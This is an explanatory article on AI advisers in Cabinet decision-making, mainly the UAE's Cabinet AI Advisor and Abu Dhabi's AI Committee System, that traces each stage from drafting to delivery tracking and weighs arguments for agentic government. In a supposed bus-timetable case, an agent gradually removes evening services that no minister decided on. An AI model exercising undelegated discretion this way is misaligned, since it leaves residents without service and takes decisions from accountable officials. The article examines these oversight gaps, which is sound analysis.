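# AI advisers in Cabinet: from drafting briefings to shaping decisions and monitoring their implementation

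## How a Cabinet decision is prepared, taken and carried out

A Cabinet is the body of senior ministers that takes a government's main collective decisions, on matters such as budgets, new laws, treaties and military action. Officials do most of the surrounding work. They research the question, draft the paper that ministers read, record the decision, and check afterwards whether the ministries have carried it out. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as summarising and drafting. Some now also use AI advisers, systems that analyse the matters before ministers and recommend what to do. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest case. In September 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its Cabinet launched a system of 32 AI advisers that also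 follow up on decisions. The effect of such a system depends on what people do at each stage now and how much freedom they have in doing it.

### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. Further training makes it follow instructions, so an official can give it a sixty-page report and ask for a one-page summary. Nobody writes down the rules it uses to produce that page, and even experts cannot work them out just by examining the numbers.

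*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes these models as "general-purpose" systems and identifies two consequences for government. An outside company often trains the model, so the ministry using it cannot fully inspect or control how the company built it. If a user asks the model to explain an answer, it generates more text, which may not reflect how it produced the answer.

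On its own, a language model only produces text in response to text. It becomes agentic when developers connect it to other software and let it work through several steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on the last result. In a Cabinet office, an agentic system might find that a ministry has missed a deadline, send a reminder, process the reply and update a progress report. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that supervising such a system takes more than checking its finished outputs, because someone must be able to watch and interrupt it while it acts. They add that it becomes harder to trace an outcome to one person's decision.

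### Drafting the paper

Suppose a transport ministry wants public money to put electric buses into regional towns. Procedures differ between countries, but the *Cabinet Handbook* (2026) of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes the whole process in enough detail to trace such a proposal through it. The transport minister first needs authority to bring the proposal to Cabinet, and commonly gets it when the prime minister approves the request after one of three annual calls for proposals. The prime minister therefore controls the agenda, which is the first point of discretion in the process.

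Officials then draft the Cabinet paper, the document in which a ministry asks the Cabinet for a decision. In Australia it has to set out the decision sought, the benefits, disadvantages and risks, the cost, and how the ministry would carry out the policy. The recommendations must make sense on their own. The sponsoring minister formally decides what the paper says, approves the draft before it circulates, and takes full responsibility for it even if officials wrote all of it.

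In practice, whoever drafts the paper makes much of the choice, by deciding whether ministers will compare electric buses with diesel ones, with a rail link or with doing nothing, which forecast of passenger numbers they will see, and which objections the paper discusses. A language model could summarise the evidence, propose the options and draft the recommendation. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, written in early 2025 by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that a generated draft can favour some political principles over others without any visible sign, and that an official who does not examine it closely may give advice based on assumptions the minister would reject.

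The Institute for Government acknowledges that human drafters have biases too, and compares checking a model's work to checking a colleague's. The comparison is only partly right, because senior officials test a paper partly by asking its author the reasons for its recommendation. That test is less reliable if the author relied on a model for the reasoning, since the model's explanation may not match how it produced its answer.

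### Comment, briefing and confidentiality

At least ten working days before the meeting, the Australian transport ministry would circulate an "Exposure Draft" to other ministries, whose comments go to the sponsoring minister but not to the Cabinet. Five working days before the meeting, it would circulate a near-final version, and the other ministries' formal comments on that version are included in the paper. Each comment can be at most half a page long. Ministers and their staff do not clear these comments, so public servants can give impartial advice directly to the Cabinet. Ministers receive the final paper three working days before they meet.

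Officials also brief their own ministers. A finance official might warn that the cost estimate for the buses leaves out new depots. The minister's private office, the small staff that manages the minister's papers and time, then decides whether to put that warning at the top of the minister's papers. Officials exercise discretion at this stage mostly by choosing what to bring to the minister's attention. An AI system could condense the comments, compare the costing with earlier papers or suggest questions for the minister to raise.

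AI advisers could also let ministers bypass their officials. The British government's Redbox tool summarised policy documents and could greatly shorten the time a minister needed to learn a new subject. It had more than 1,000 users when the Institute for Government wrote about it. Better-informed ministers can challenge officials more effectively, but they may also become attached to superficial talking points, and private offices may lose some of their ability to decide what deserves a minister's attention. These are reasoned expectations from people who know Whitehall, and the paper does not measure either effect.

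At the comment stage, several ministries read the same proposal because each has different interests and knowledge. If they all drafted their comments with the same model, the Cabinet would receive as many comments as before, but they might be less independent of one another.

Cabinet confidentiality, the rule that papers and discussions stay private, constrains any such use. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet requires officials to circulate Cabinet documents through a dedicated system, CabNet+, which records who has opened them. The department also forbids copying their text into departmental computer systems. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tells staff to keep security-classified information out of public AI tools. An AI adviser that works on real Cabinet papers would therefore have to run inside CabNet+, or the government would have to change its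 rules. Officials' prompts and the AI's answers would presumably need the same protection, since either could reveal what ministers are about to consider.

### Deliberation and collective responsibility

In Britain, as the Institute for Government's *Cabinet* describes it, the responsible minister introduces the item, colleagues give their views, and the prime minister sums up the discussion and any decision. Officials take the minutes but do not join in. In New Zealand too, votes are rare and ministers usually reach consensus, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Items for consideration by Cabinet*. This gives the chair more discretion than a vote would allow. The Commission on Political Power's *Options Paper 7*, on reform of the British Cabinet, treats the ability to determine the conclusion without a vote as one of the prime minister's subtler powers.

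An AI system could answer factual questions during a Cabinet meeting, set out the consequences of a compromise, or recommend one. In Britain, this would allow software to speak in a meeting where, by convention, the officials present do not. AI might have more influence over decisions made without a meeting. Many British decisions go through a "write-round", in which a minister writes to the members of a Cabinet committee asking them to agree, and any who object write to the chair. Because the exchange is all text, a language model could draft the request, summarise it for each recipient and draft every reply.

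The importance of the meeting itself is open to dispute. The Institute for Government reports a general view that the British Cabinet rubber-stamps what key ministers have already decided, although much depends on the prime minister of the day. Where that view is right, the drafting and briefing stages matter most, and AI would have its effect before the Cabinet meets.

Cabinet decisions are subject to collective responsibility. The Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility* divides this convention into a right to frank private discussion before a decision and a duty on every minister to support the outcome or resign. Governments sometimes relax it, as Britain did in 2016 so that ministers could campaign on either side of the referendum on EU membership. Cabinet discussions are kept secret because ministers may have to defend a policy they argued against, and they can argue freely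 only if colleagues keep the disagreement private. Ministers might well speak more carefully if they knew that an AI system was processing their remarks.

Collective responsibility concerns the government as a whole, while ministerial accountability is a minister's duty to explain and answer for decisions to a parliament, head of government or ruler, and to face consequences. The Politics Teacher's *What are Ministerial and Collective Responsibility?*, a teaching resource, describes British ministers' duty to inform Parliament and explain their decisions through question time and select committees. In theory, British ministers also take responsibility for their civil servants' mistakes, though in practice they now resign only over their own blunders. Civil servants in turn answer to ministers. Software has no place in this chain of accountability, so guidance from Australia's Department of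 Finance reserves final decisions for people. That does not establish how much of the thinking behind a decision was done by the person who made it.

### Minutes, instructions and delegation

Ministries act on the written minute, even if ministers remember the discussion differently. In Australia, only notetakers from the prime minister's department may take notes. They draft the minute, the Cabinet Secretary approves it, and relevant departments receive it two working days after the meeting. According to a 2001 British Cabinet Office guide, cited in the Iraq Inquiry's *Decision-making within government*, the purpose of minutes is to tell those who must act precisely what to do and to give the reasons for the conclusion.

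Writing the minute of a Cabinet discussion takes judgement. If ministers agreed to the buses "provided the charging points are affordable", the notetaker has to decide whether to record a binding condition or a vague hope. A language model could draft a minute moments after the meeting, but it would need a recording or full notes to work from, and Cabinets have deliberately avoided keeping a full account. The historic British rules in *Questions of Procedure for Ministers* instructed the Cabinet's secretary to avoid, as far as practicable, recording the opinions of particular ministers. New Zealand keeps no formal record of the detail of discussion. The recording or full notes would therefore be a new addition to the decision record, the stored account of what people proposed, advised, decided and did.

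The Cabinet then depends on others to carry out its decision. Individual ministers generally hold the legal and financial powers needed, and the Institute for Government observes that a Cabinet decision does not guarantee any change in practice. Ministers also delegate, leaving officials to act within the agreed policy. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises ministers to keep the delegated day-to-day management of a portfolio away from Cabinet unless it is significant or controversial. For the buses, officials would choose which towns come first, write the tender and set the timetable.

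An AI system could turn the minute into a list of tasks, each with an owner and a deadline, and an agentic one could also send the instructions. Writing the list takes judgment, because someone has to decide what "regional towns" means before anyone can order a bus. Ministers give officials the discretion to make that choice, but if a system makes it and no official reviews the list, the system is exercising discretion that nobody decided to delegate to it.

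### Tracking delivery

Many governments have a central delivery unit to track what happens after a decision. The Institute for Government's *Many 'delivery units' fail to live up to expectations* (2017) defines these units as small teams that gather and analyse performance data and report directly to a national leader. Tony Blair's government created the best-known one in 2001 under Michael Barber. According to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*, it tracked 17 sets of targets across four British departments, supporting and challenging the departments while they stayed responsible for results. Conway and Howes, who consider the model a success, stress that it covered only a small number of priorities. Delivery units often work through "stocktakes", regular progress reviews that the Institute for Government says are often quarterly. Australia's Cabinet has a Priority and Delivery Committee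 of three ministers, chaired by the prime minister.

A delivery unit monitors programmes rather than running them, but it chooses what to count and how to rate it. A bus scheme, for example, can look excellent when judged by buses ordered but poor when judged by passengers carried. An AI system could collect the figures every day, chase ministries that had not replied, and rate progress on hundreds of decisions instead of the handful that a small team can cover. But more frequent reports are no more accurate than the data that ministries supply. The Institute for Government has found that a delivery unit which has lost its influence can leave a government falsely confident that someone is properly monitoring its programmes, and a dashboard updated every day could do the same.

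### Accountability without a parliament that can dismiss the government

The UAE also has a Cabinet, and ministries that carry out decisions, but its ministers answer to different people. In a parliamentary system, the government must keep the confidence of an elected chamber. The UAE's Cabinet works under the supervision of the President and the Federal Supreme Council, according to the official page *Government in the United Arab Emirates*. The council consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. Country Studies, in an account from the early 1990s, describes ministers as individually and collectively answerable to the President and the council. The Federal National Council is consultative. Some of its members are elected and the rulers choose the rest, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of the United Arab Emirates*.

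Emirati ministers therefore answer for decisions to those above them. If AI advice on the buses proved poor, a British minister could face public questions from the opposition and a select committee. In the UAE, the questions most likely to lead to a minister's dismissal would come from the President, the rulers or the prime minister, and outsiders might never learn of them.

### From one document to the whole sequence

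A drafting tool affects one document. If it leaves the depots out of the bus costing, a finance official may catch the mistake in the comments, a minister may raise it in the meeting, or the delivery unit may discover it a year later. Much of the procedure's protection against error comes from these people having different information and different reasons to object.

An AI adviser that stays with a decision throughout could link the original forecast to the eventual result and show ministers which kinds of estimate tend to fail, which is hard to do when staff move on and files get lost. But fewer people then look at the decision afresh, and one system can influence which question ministers consider, what they decide and how the result is later judged. Suppose that the system frames the choice as electric buses against diesel ones, recommends electric, drafts a minute that makes "buses in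 service" the aim, assigns the tasks and later reports that nearly all the buses are running. Each statement could be accurate while residents still cannot get to work, because the system never offered a rail link as an option or counted passengers.

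## What governments have installed and what they have disclosed

The UAE announced plans to use AI in lawmaking before it announced an AI adviser for its ministers. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within the General Secretariat, the staff who organise the Cabinet's business. According to the Dubai Media Office, the office's system would track new legislation worldwide and find gaps and inconsistencies in Emirati law. That May, the General Secretariat presented a fuller plan to more than 120 federal and local government leaders. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes how the system would simulate a regulation's effects in advance, measure them afterwards, and connect to government databases to monitor compliance and enforce the rules immediately. People would still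 approve and issue the regulations.

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, extended the plan to the Cabinet itself on 20 June 2025. He announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. His post on X, quoted in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, listed its tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them immediately and providing technical advice. He did not explain what membership involved, such as whether the software would follow discussions or only answer ministers' questions. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* confirms the appointment, describing the software as an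 advisory member of these boards, but cites no meeting at which it gave advice.

Official statements in 2026 differed on how much AI should do. In January Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, told an audience in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). In April the prime minister wrote, in a post that The National later quoted, that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" and would become the government's "executive partner". He wanted AI agents to deliver half of government services within two years. Neither statement sets a rule for Cabinet meetings. By May the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 AI assistants, according to a speech its minister gave to officials, reported in *Al Gergawi* (2026) by the state news agency WAM.

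The Cabinet then launched the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September 2026. The launch announcement does not explain whether the system replaces the previous year's "advisory member", supplements it, or is the same software under a new name.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies can build, run and share AI agents through a single secure gateway. According to WAM (2026), the strategy aims to move 50% of government operations, services and procedures to models supported by agentic AI and to train 80,000 federal employees. Both figures had already appeared in a framework the Cabinet announced in May. The government puts its entire federal workforce at 80,000.

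The strategy also aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. This may mean a 90% cut in errors, since accuracy cannot rise by 90% if, for example, 95 of every 100 outputs are already correct. WAM gives no baseline or method of measurement. The AI measures it reports from that meeting are all approvals or targets, and it gives no results from the Cabinet AI Advisor, which the Cabinet had launched twelve weeks earlier.

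### The claim that lawmaking became 70 percent faster

The best-known figure about AI in the UAE's government is a forecast. In April 2025 the Dubai Media Office announced that the regulatory system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent" by reducing the time and effort needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. In May the General Secretariat likewise expected the system to shorten the legislative cycle from months to weeks.

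Middle East AI News, whose articles carry a note that AI helped to write and edit them, later reported the forecast as a result. In its article on the June 2025 announcement, the outlet wrote that the system had proved itself by accelerating lawmaking by 70 percent, and that the national rollout followed a successful trial in the Cabinet. The outlet cited no data for the trial, and the prime minister's statement as The National quoted it does not mention one. Its report on the September 2026 launch refers to "early 2025 regulatory intelligence trials" that made legislative drafting up to 70 percent faster, but elsewhere describes the project as "designed to" achieve that speed.

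The official timeline also makes it unlikely that anyone has measured the forecast 70 percent gain. In January 2026, nine months after the forecast, the UAE Cabinet reported that the government was "currently developing" the regulatory system. A team can test parts of an unfinished system, but to establish a 70 percent gain it would need to compare how long similar laws take with and without the software. The government has published no such comparison.

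The number is also ambiguous. It could mean that the process runs 70 percent faster, which would cut ten months to about six, or that it takes 70 percent less time, which would cut ten months to three. "Up to" makes either figure a maximum, which a single simple regulation could reach. The government's own white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", according to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

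### What the Cabinet AI Advisor does

Most of what the public knows about the Cabinet AI Advisor comes from one official text of 2 September. WAM (2026) and the Dubai Media Office published it in almost identical words, and other outlets summarised it, so agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. The text describes what the designers intend the system to do, but gives no example of a proposal the system has analysed.

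The system covers the programmes, policies and legislation that come before the Cabinet. Its 32 AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and compare it with practice in other countries and with the UAE's national priorities. The National adds that the system links new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions and makes a final recommendation on each topic. In the earlier example of electric buses, it might estimate the cost to the budget, the effect on local employers, how many residents could reach work and the change in emissions. It might also find that the Cabinet had already promised the same money to a rail scheme.

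Making a recommendation also requires deciding how much extra spending a given cut in emissions justifies, because these effects do not share a unit. Ministers could set such weights in advance, the developers could write them into the system's instructions, or a language model could strike a balance without stating any weights. The official text does not specify which of these happens or how the 32 advisers divide the work. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), explains that designers can give each assistant a specialism and run the analyses at the same time, instead of passing a file from team to team. He is describing what such systems can do and does not claim to have seen the inside of this one.

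According to WAM, the advisers draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". A common way to build such a restriction is to have software search a database of the approved documents for relevant passages and give them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them. This can reduce the risk that an unreliable web page shapes a Cabinet recommendation, but what the model learned in training can still affect how it reads the passages and what it leaves out.

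The restriction also gives power to whoever approves the sources. If the list includes the transport ministry's passenger forecasts but no survey of where people travel, the system could assess the bus scheme thoroughly and still overlook residents who need a train. An official who wanted a different recommendation could change the list without changing the software or the Cabinet paper.

The announcement is least specific about follow-up. Sheikh Mohammed said the system would work with ministers "24 hours a day" to follow up on decisions and their implementation. That could mean reading progress reports, connecting to ministries' databases, sending reminders or rating each ministry's performance, which would give the system very different amounts of influence. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), published nine days after the launch, Mohammed Alketbi, a specialist in agentic AI, says such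 a system can break an objective into tasks, monitor developments and identify when further action may be needed. He places this work in the "next phase" of AI in government, so his account does not establish that the Cabinet's system already does it. He and the other experts in the article belong to a national training programme, so they are informed commentators but not outside evaluators.

The federal government has another AI system for measuring performance, the Proactive Government Performance System. The Dubai Media Office listed its projected benefits, including more than 250,000 hours saved each year. The government has not announced a link between this system and the Cabinet AI Advisor, though one would give the Advisor a ready supply of data.

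The Cabinet AI Advisor also serves the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, a committee that examines proposals and reviews how ministries carry out national strategies. Some proposals go through both bodies. For example, the council reviewed the agentic AI strategy on 9 September, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), and the Cabinet approved it in November. If the same advisers analyse a proposal at both stages, the second analysis does not give the Cabinet an independent check. Based on the official description, the system would have assessed this strategy, which expands the use of systems like itself, but neither report indicates whether it did.

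On the day of the launch, the Cabinet also approved rules for autonomous vehicles, an AI curriculum for every school, an ecotourism policy, and the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements. Few ministers could read the full papers on all of these, so a short recommendation on each item would be useful, and in many cases it might be the only analysis they read.

### A system for issuing decisions

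At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved what WAM's English text calls "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework". Agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor support it, and it is meant to keep work continuous and make decisions quickly. Reports of the launch often conflate the system with the AI Advisor.

The Arabic word in 24.ae's report is *nizam*, which can mean a technical system or a set of rules. The Cabinet may therefore have approved new software, a new procedure, or both. It could be a modest tool that writes up a decision already taken as a formal text, checks it against existing law and sends it to the ministries. The phrase about continuity also fits a procedure for taking decisions between meetings, like the British write-round, with AI analysis attached to each request. The prime minister's remark that day, that the government's "decisions are continuous",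 fits that reading but is too general to prove it.

Neither version of the text states that AI can issue a decision by itself or that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. General Emirati statements do call for human control. The General Secretariat reserved the approval of regulations for people, and its January 2026 white paper sets out a framework in which humans remain the decision-makers at every critical point, as UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports. These commitments show what the General Secretariat favours, but they concern the regulatory system. Cabinet decisions cover much more than regulations, and the government has not published the rules of the new procedure.

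### Abu Dhabi's AI Committee System

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has published a clearer account of what its AI does around a meeting. Its Executive Council, which acts as the emirate's Cabinet, first used an agentic platform called the AI Committee System at a meeting reported on 17 September 2026. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the crown prince, chaired the meeting. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled chairs first council meeting to use agentic AI* gives the fullest description.

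Before the meeting, the platform analyses the proposals and helps to prepare an executive summary of every agenda item. Elsewhere, private offices and central officials do this briefing work. A summary can save members hours, but it also determines which objections they see first.

During the meeting, the platform supplies comments and questions and helps members check facts, raise observations and propose recommendations. In most Cabinets, only ministers would do these things aloud. Gulf News does not say whether every member sees the platform's questions or only the chair does. Questions on a shared screen could put pressure on the minister who must answer them, while questions shown only to the chair could give the chair an advantage.

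The value of the fact-checking depends on the sources the platform uses. If it compares a minister's statement with the papers for the meeting, it can catch a misquoted figure but not an error in the papers. It would need other data to find those errors, such as the records of the department that runs the service.

After the meeting, the platform prepares minutes, detailed reports, and a summary of recommendations and the action they require. According to Gulf News, this clarifies which bodies are responsible for each task. The platform also follows the proceedings in real time, so it must receive some record of the discussion. The published reports do not specify how long the council keeps that record or who can read it.

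Gulf News and The National both report that outputs and decisions can be traced to their source papers. A member who doubts a number in the summary can therefore open the paper it came from. Tracing would not show why the platform included one objection in the summary and left out another, or what the papers failed to consider.

Of the decisions the council took at this first meeting, the expansion of the Al Ghad Nurseries is the easiest to follow. The project has enrolled 3,253 children, 80 percent of whom have working mothers, in ten nurseries in Abu Dhabi and Al Ain. Sheikh Khaled approved increasing capacity from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029 and extending the project to Al Dhafra. The government expects this to create more than 1,000 jobs for Emirati women. If new nurseries were the same size as the existing ones, the emirate would need about thirty more in roughly three years.

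Both newspapers report the decision and the use of AI, but they do not connect the two. They do not say whether the platform recommended 12,000 places, flagged a risk that the emirate could not recruit enough staff, or merely summarised a figure officials had already settled. The reports are good evidence that the council used the platform, but they show almost nothing about how much it influenced the decision.

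### Narrower tools and different roles elsewhere

Other governments have mostly used AI for one part of the Cabinet process or outside Cabinet business. Britain's Redbox, a document-summarising tool, helped individuals read faster but was not an official adviser to the Cabinet as a whole. Australia's trial of AI in Cabinet submissions covered the drafting stage.

Ukraine is testing something closer to the UAE's impact assessments. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation has AI examine government resolutions and produce a table of their likely effects, according to Channel 24's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without mistakes"). The table rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative. It also shows whether the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular company gains. A ministry has little reason to volunteer who gains from a measure it sponsors,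 so the tool could give ministers information that an ordinary Cabinet paper lacks.

The Ukrainian ministry plans to give the prime minister and the speaker of parliament an AI brief on every bill and Cabinet decision before final approval. Officials have also discussed asking a model for budget options, such as a budget that produces 2 percent growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. Channel 24 describes the present tool as a test whose results users cannot yet fully rely on, and the ministry leaves the final decision to a person. Better statistics are needed first, because officials have sometimes waited two weeks for data that was out of date when it arrived.

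Bulgaria's experiment is much smaller. In June 2026 Ivan Vasilev, the minister of innovation and digital transformation, invited a humanoid robot named Robert to join an informal, all-AI advisory council. Robert accepted on stage at a technology conference, according to BNT's *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* (2026). The council advises one ministry on long-term questions and cannot make decisions. Robert was its only member at launch. The conference exchange showed that the robot could give a suitable reply, but did not test whether it could analyse a Cabinet paper.

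In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with responsibility for public procurement. Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens obtain official documents. Rama argued that software would be immune to bribes and threats. The opposition Democratic Party went to court, contending that the constitution allows only real people to serve in the government and that an algorithm cannot bear criminal liability. The actress whose face and voice Diella uses has objected that she agreed to appear only as the website's assistant.

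Diella's operators have since been accused of manipulating public tenders. Rama's argument that software is incorruptible did not cover the people behind it. Despite its ministerial title, Diella is a poor comparison for the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor. Diella's announced task is to manage and control public contracts, whereas the Advisor analyses the policies that ministers discuss together.

The table shows the stage of decision-making at which each government uses AI. "None announced" means official descriptions include no role for AI at that stage.

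| Stage | UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Abu Dhabi AI Committee System | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | None announced; the separate regulatory system is meant to help draft laws | None announced | Australia: trial in Cabinet submissions |
| Briefing | Assesses impact, finds related past decisions, recommends | Analyses proposals, helps to summarise each agenda item | UK: Redbox summaries, in use in early 2025. Ukraine: ratings of government resolutions, in testing |
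| Discussion | None announced | Offers questions, fact-checks and recommendations | None announced |
| Recording and issuing | Supports the separate system for issuing decisions | Prepares minutes and reports | None announced |
| Follow-up | Follows decisions and their implementation | Lists actions and clarifies who is responsible | None announced |
| Outside Cabinet business | None announced | None announced | Bulgaria: informal advice to one ministry, experimental. Albania: Diella, for procurement, appointed in 2025 and under legal challenge |

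The two Emirati systems are unusual because they cover several consecutive stages. Abu Dhabi's is described as having a role in the meeting, while the federal system has a broader official mandate to track decisions afterwards.

### What the UAE and Abu Dhabi have not disclosed

News about Emirati government AI often mentions companies, but usually in connection with other projects, and none of the coverage cited here identifies who built the Cabinet AI Advisor. Presight, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, and the consultancy PwC worked on the white paper about the regulatory system, and PwC describes itself as a strategic partner in designing that system. Microsoft and Inception42 have a project to bring Emirati AI agents into Microsoft's office software, but the technology site tbreak (2026) notes that it is separate from the Cabinet's tool. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees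 expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that the partners joined the government's wider AI ecosystem on 27 November. The Cabinet also added a section on AI procurement to federal financial policies in November, which could make future contracts easier to follow if the government publishes them.

Official accounts of the two systems up to late November 2026 leave out the following:

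- The language models they use, and whether the 32 federal advisers all run on the same one. If they do, their agreement means less than agreement among 32 officials, because a single flaw could affect every assessment.
- The suppliers, and what those companies can see or change. The November strategy wants at least 90% of agentic AI systems to run on secure government infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions. The government has not stated whether the Cabinet's system is one.
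- Error rates, and any evaluation by the developers or by outsiders. There is no published figure for how often an impact assessment proved wrong, a summary omitted something important or a draft minute misstated what members had agreed.
- How often ministers reject or change a recommendation, and whether they must give a reason. Even a published rate would need care, since ministers who accept nearly everything might have excellent advice or might have stopped checking it.
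- Who approves the federal system's "inputs and sources", who can add or remove one, and whether ministers learn of a change before they read the next recommendation.
- What follow-up involves in practice, including whether the federal system can contact officials or assign them work without a person's approval.
- Whether any Cabinet decision can issue without deliberation, and who must sign it if it can.

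Security may justify some of this silence. Publishing the full list of sources or the technical design could help an attacker, and Cabinet papers are confidential. That reasoning hardly applies to an overall error rate or a rule on who signs decisions. Sultan AlRaeesi, one of the Emirati experts WAM interviewed in September, called for governance frameworks covering transparency, validation and accountability as AI takes a larger part in policymaking. Ukraine's ministry has at least publicly acknowledged that its tool still makes mistakes.

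## Three views of how far AI should follow a decision

The importance of the gaps in the Emirati disclosures depends on how far an AI adviser should go. Some people want AI involved in a decision from the first analysis until ministries have carried it out. Others accept AI that prepares papers and tracks progress, provided people make the decision and judge the results. A third group would keep AI out of the political part of a minister's work, whatever else it does in government. Few of the people who hold these views were writing about Cabinets. Outside the UAE, they mostly discuss ministries, regulators or government in general, so applying their views to a Cabinet adviser takes some inference.

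### AI should follow a decision through to delivery

The UAE's leaders have made the boldest public case. NDTV Profit's *World's First* reports that Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, called AI the government's "executive partner" in April 2026, meaning that it was no longer just a support tool. In May he said that AI "now helps design programmes and policies", according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In September Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the deputy prime minister, told the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which he chairs, that the government would use agentic AI "to shape policies and decisions" as well as to improve services (WAM, 2026). The Cabinet AI Advisor combines these ambitions in one system that recommends a course of action and then follows up on it. Sheikh Mohammed said its purpose is "faster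 and more accurate decisions", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026).

These statements set out goals and give few reasons. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, gives a fuller argument. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, used to be Estonia's chief information officer, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, an article on a later edition. He agrees with the Emirati leaders, but he also has a connection with the UAE. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reports that he addressed a government retreat there in May 2026 and cited the country as an example of a government that drives technological change.

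Ilves and colleagues start from the order in which governments work. Officials draft a policy, politicians debate and decide it, and only then does anyone carry it out. The policy then tends to stay the same while conditions change, because amending it means repeating the whole process. Benefit formulas and tax codes, for example, fall behind the economy. Corrections, when they come, usually rest on old data, political compromise or expert judgement. In their white paper, Ilves and colleagues propose that AI agents test alternative designs before a decision, watch for failures while the policy is running, and correct it as they go.

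In the scheme to put electric buses into regional towns, a quarterly review might reveal in the spring that the evening buses have run empty since the autumn. An agent that reads the operators' data every day could report it within weeks. It could also keep a record of why the Cabinet chose those towns, which a department easily loses when the responsible official moves on. Ilves and colleagues note that in some countries a large group of civil servants will retire over the next decade. They also cite the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who contrasts the slow and "lossy" way people pass on knowledge with AI systems that could merge what each has learned. Patel was imagining fully automated companies, so his contrast illustrates the hope that AI could preserve a government's knowledge but is not evidence for it.

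Supporters can add that human advisers are partial too. The official who designed the bus scheme has a career interest in its success and may be slow to tell a minister it is failing. Bulgaria's innovation ministry wants AI only to advise, but it values an adviser that does not lobby or keep quiet about awkward questions. Software has no career interests of its own, though the people who choose its sources and write its instructions still have careers to protect.

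The claim that AI closes the gap between decision and delivery is more convincing for some causes of failure than for others. A ministry may miss a deadline because nobody noticed it, because the minute was vague, or because two departments each thought the other was responsible. Software that reads every report could plausibly help with any of these. But the buses may also be held up because the towns cannot recruit drivers, the grid cannot supply the depots, or a local authority opposes the route. An early warning is useful in those cases, but somebody still has to find the money, the staff or the agreement. Ilves and colleagues concede part of this, calling technology alone "no panacea" and asking for institutional reform alongside it. The UAE has not published a figure showing that ministries carry out more Cabinet decisions, or carry them out sooner, with the system than without it.

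*The Agentic State* supports the Emirati position only in part. It goes further in that legislators would set broad goals and agents would adjust specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health, at the lowest total cost, and let the agent work out how. Ilves and colleagues accept that the boundary between carrying out a policy and changing it would become porous. The white paper is more cautious in that it does not treat full automation of policymaking as the starting point. Ilves and colleagues ask whether it would be sensible to experiment first in executive agencies, which work below the level of legislation. The paper does not cover AI safety and ethics.

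The hardest objection concerns responsibility. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that it is hard to trace an agentic system's actions to one person's decision. If so, discretion can shift away from the people who are supposed to exercise it. Suppose the Cabinet tells an agent to run the buses at the lowest cost per passenger. Over a year the agent makes two hundred small changes to the timetable, each within its instructions. Together they leave three towns with no service after six o'clock, though no minister decided on that.

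Ilves and colleagues answer with four safeguards. The agent would log the reasoning behind every decision. People could contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running. The law would tie each agent to a responsible person or institution. The government would publish figures on fairness, errors and quality for as long as the service ran. In the bus case, the published figures and the right to object would probably help most, since residents could see the evening services disappearing and complain. The log would help less, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable. A named official would give residents someone to blame, but could prevent the outcome only with enough time to notice the pattern.

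### AI may prepare and track, but people must decide and assess

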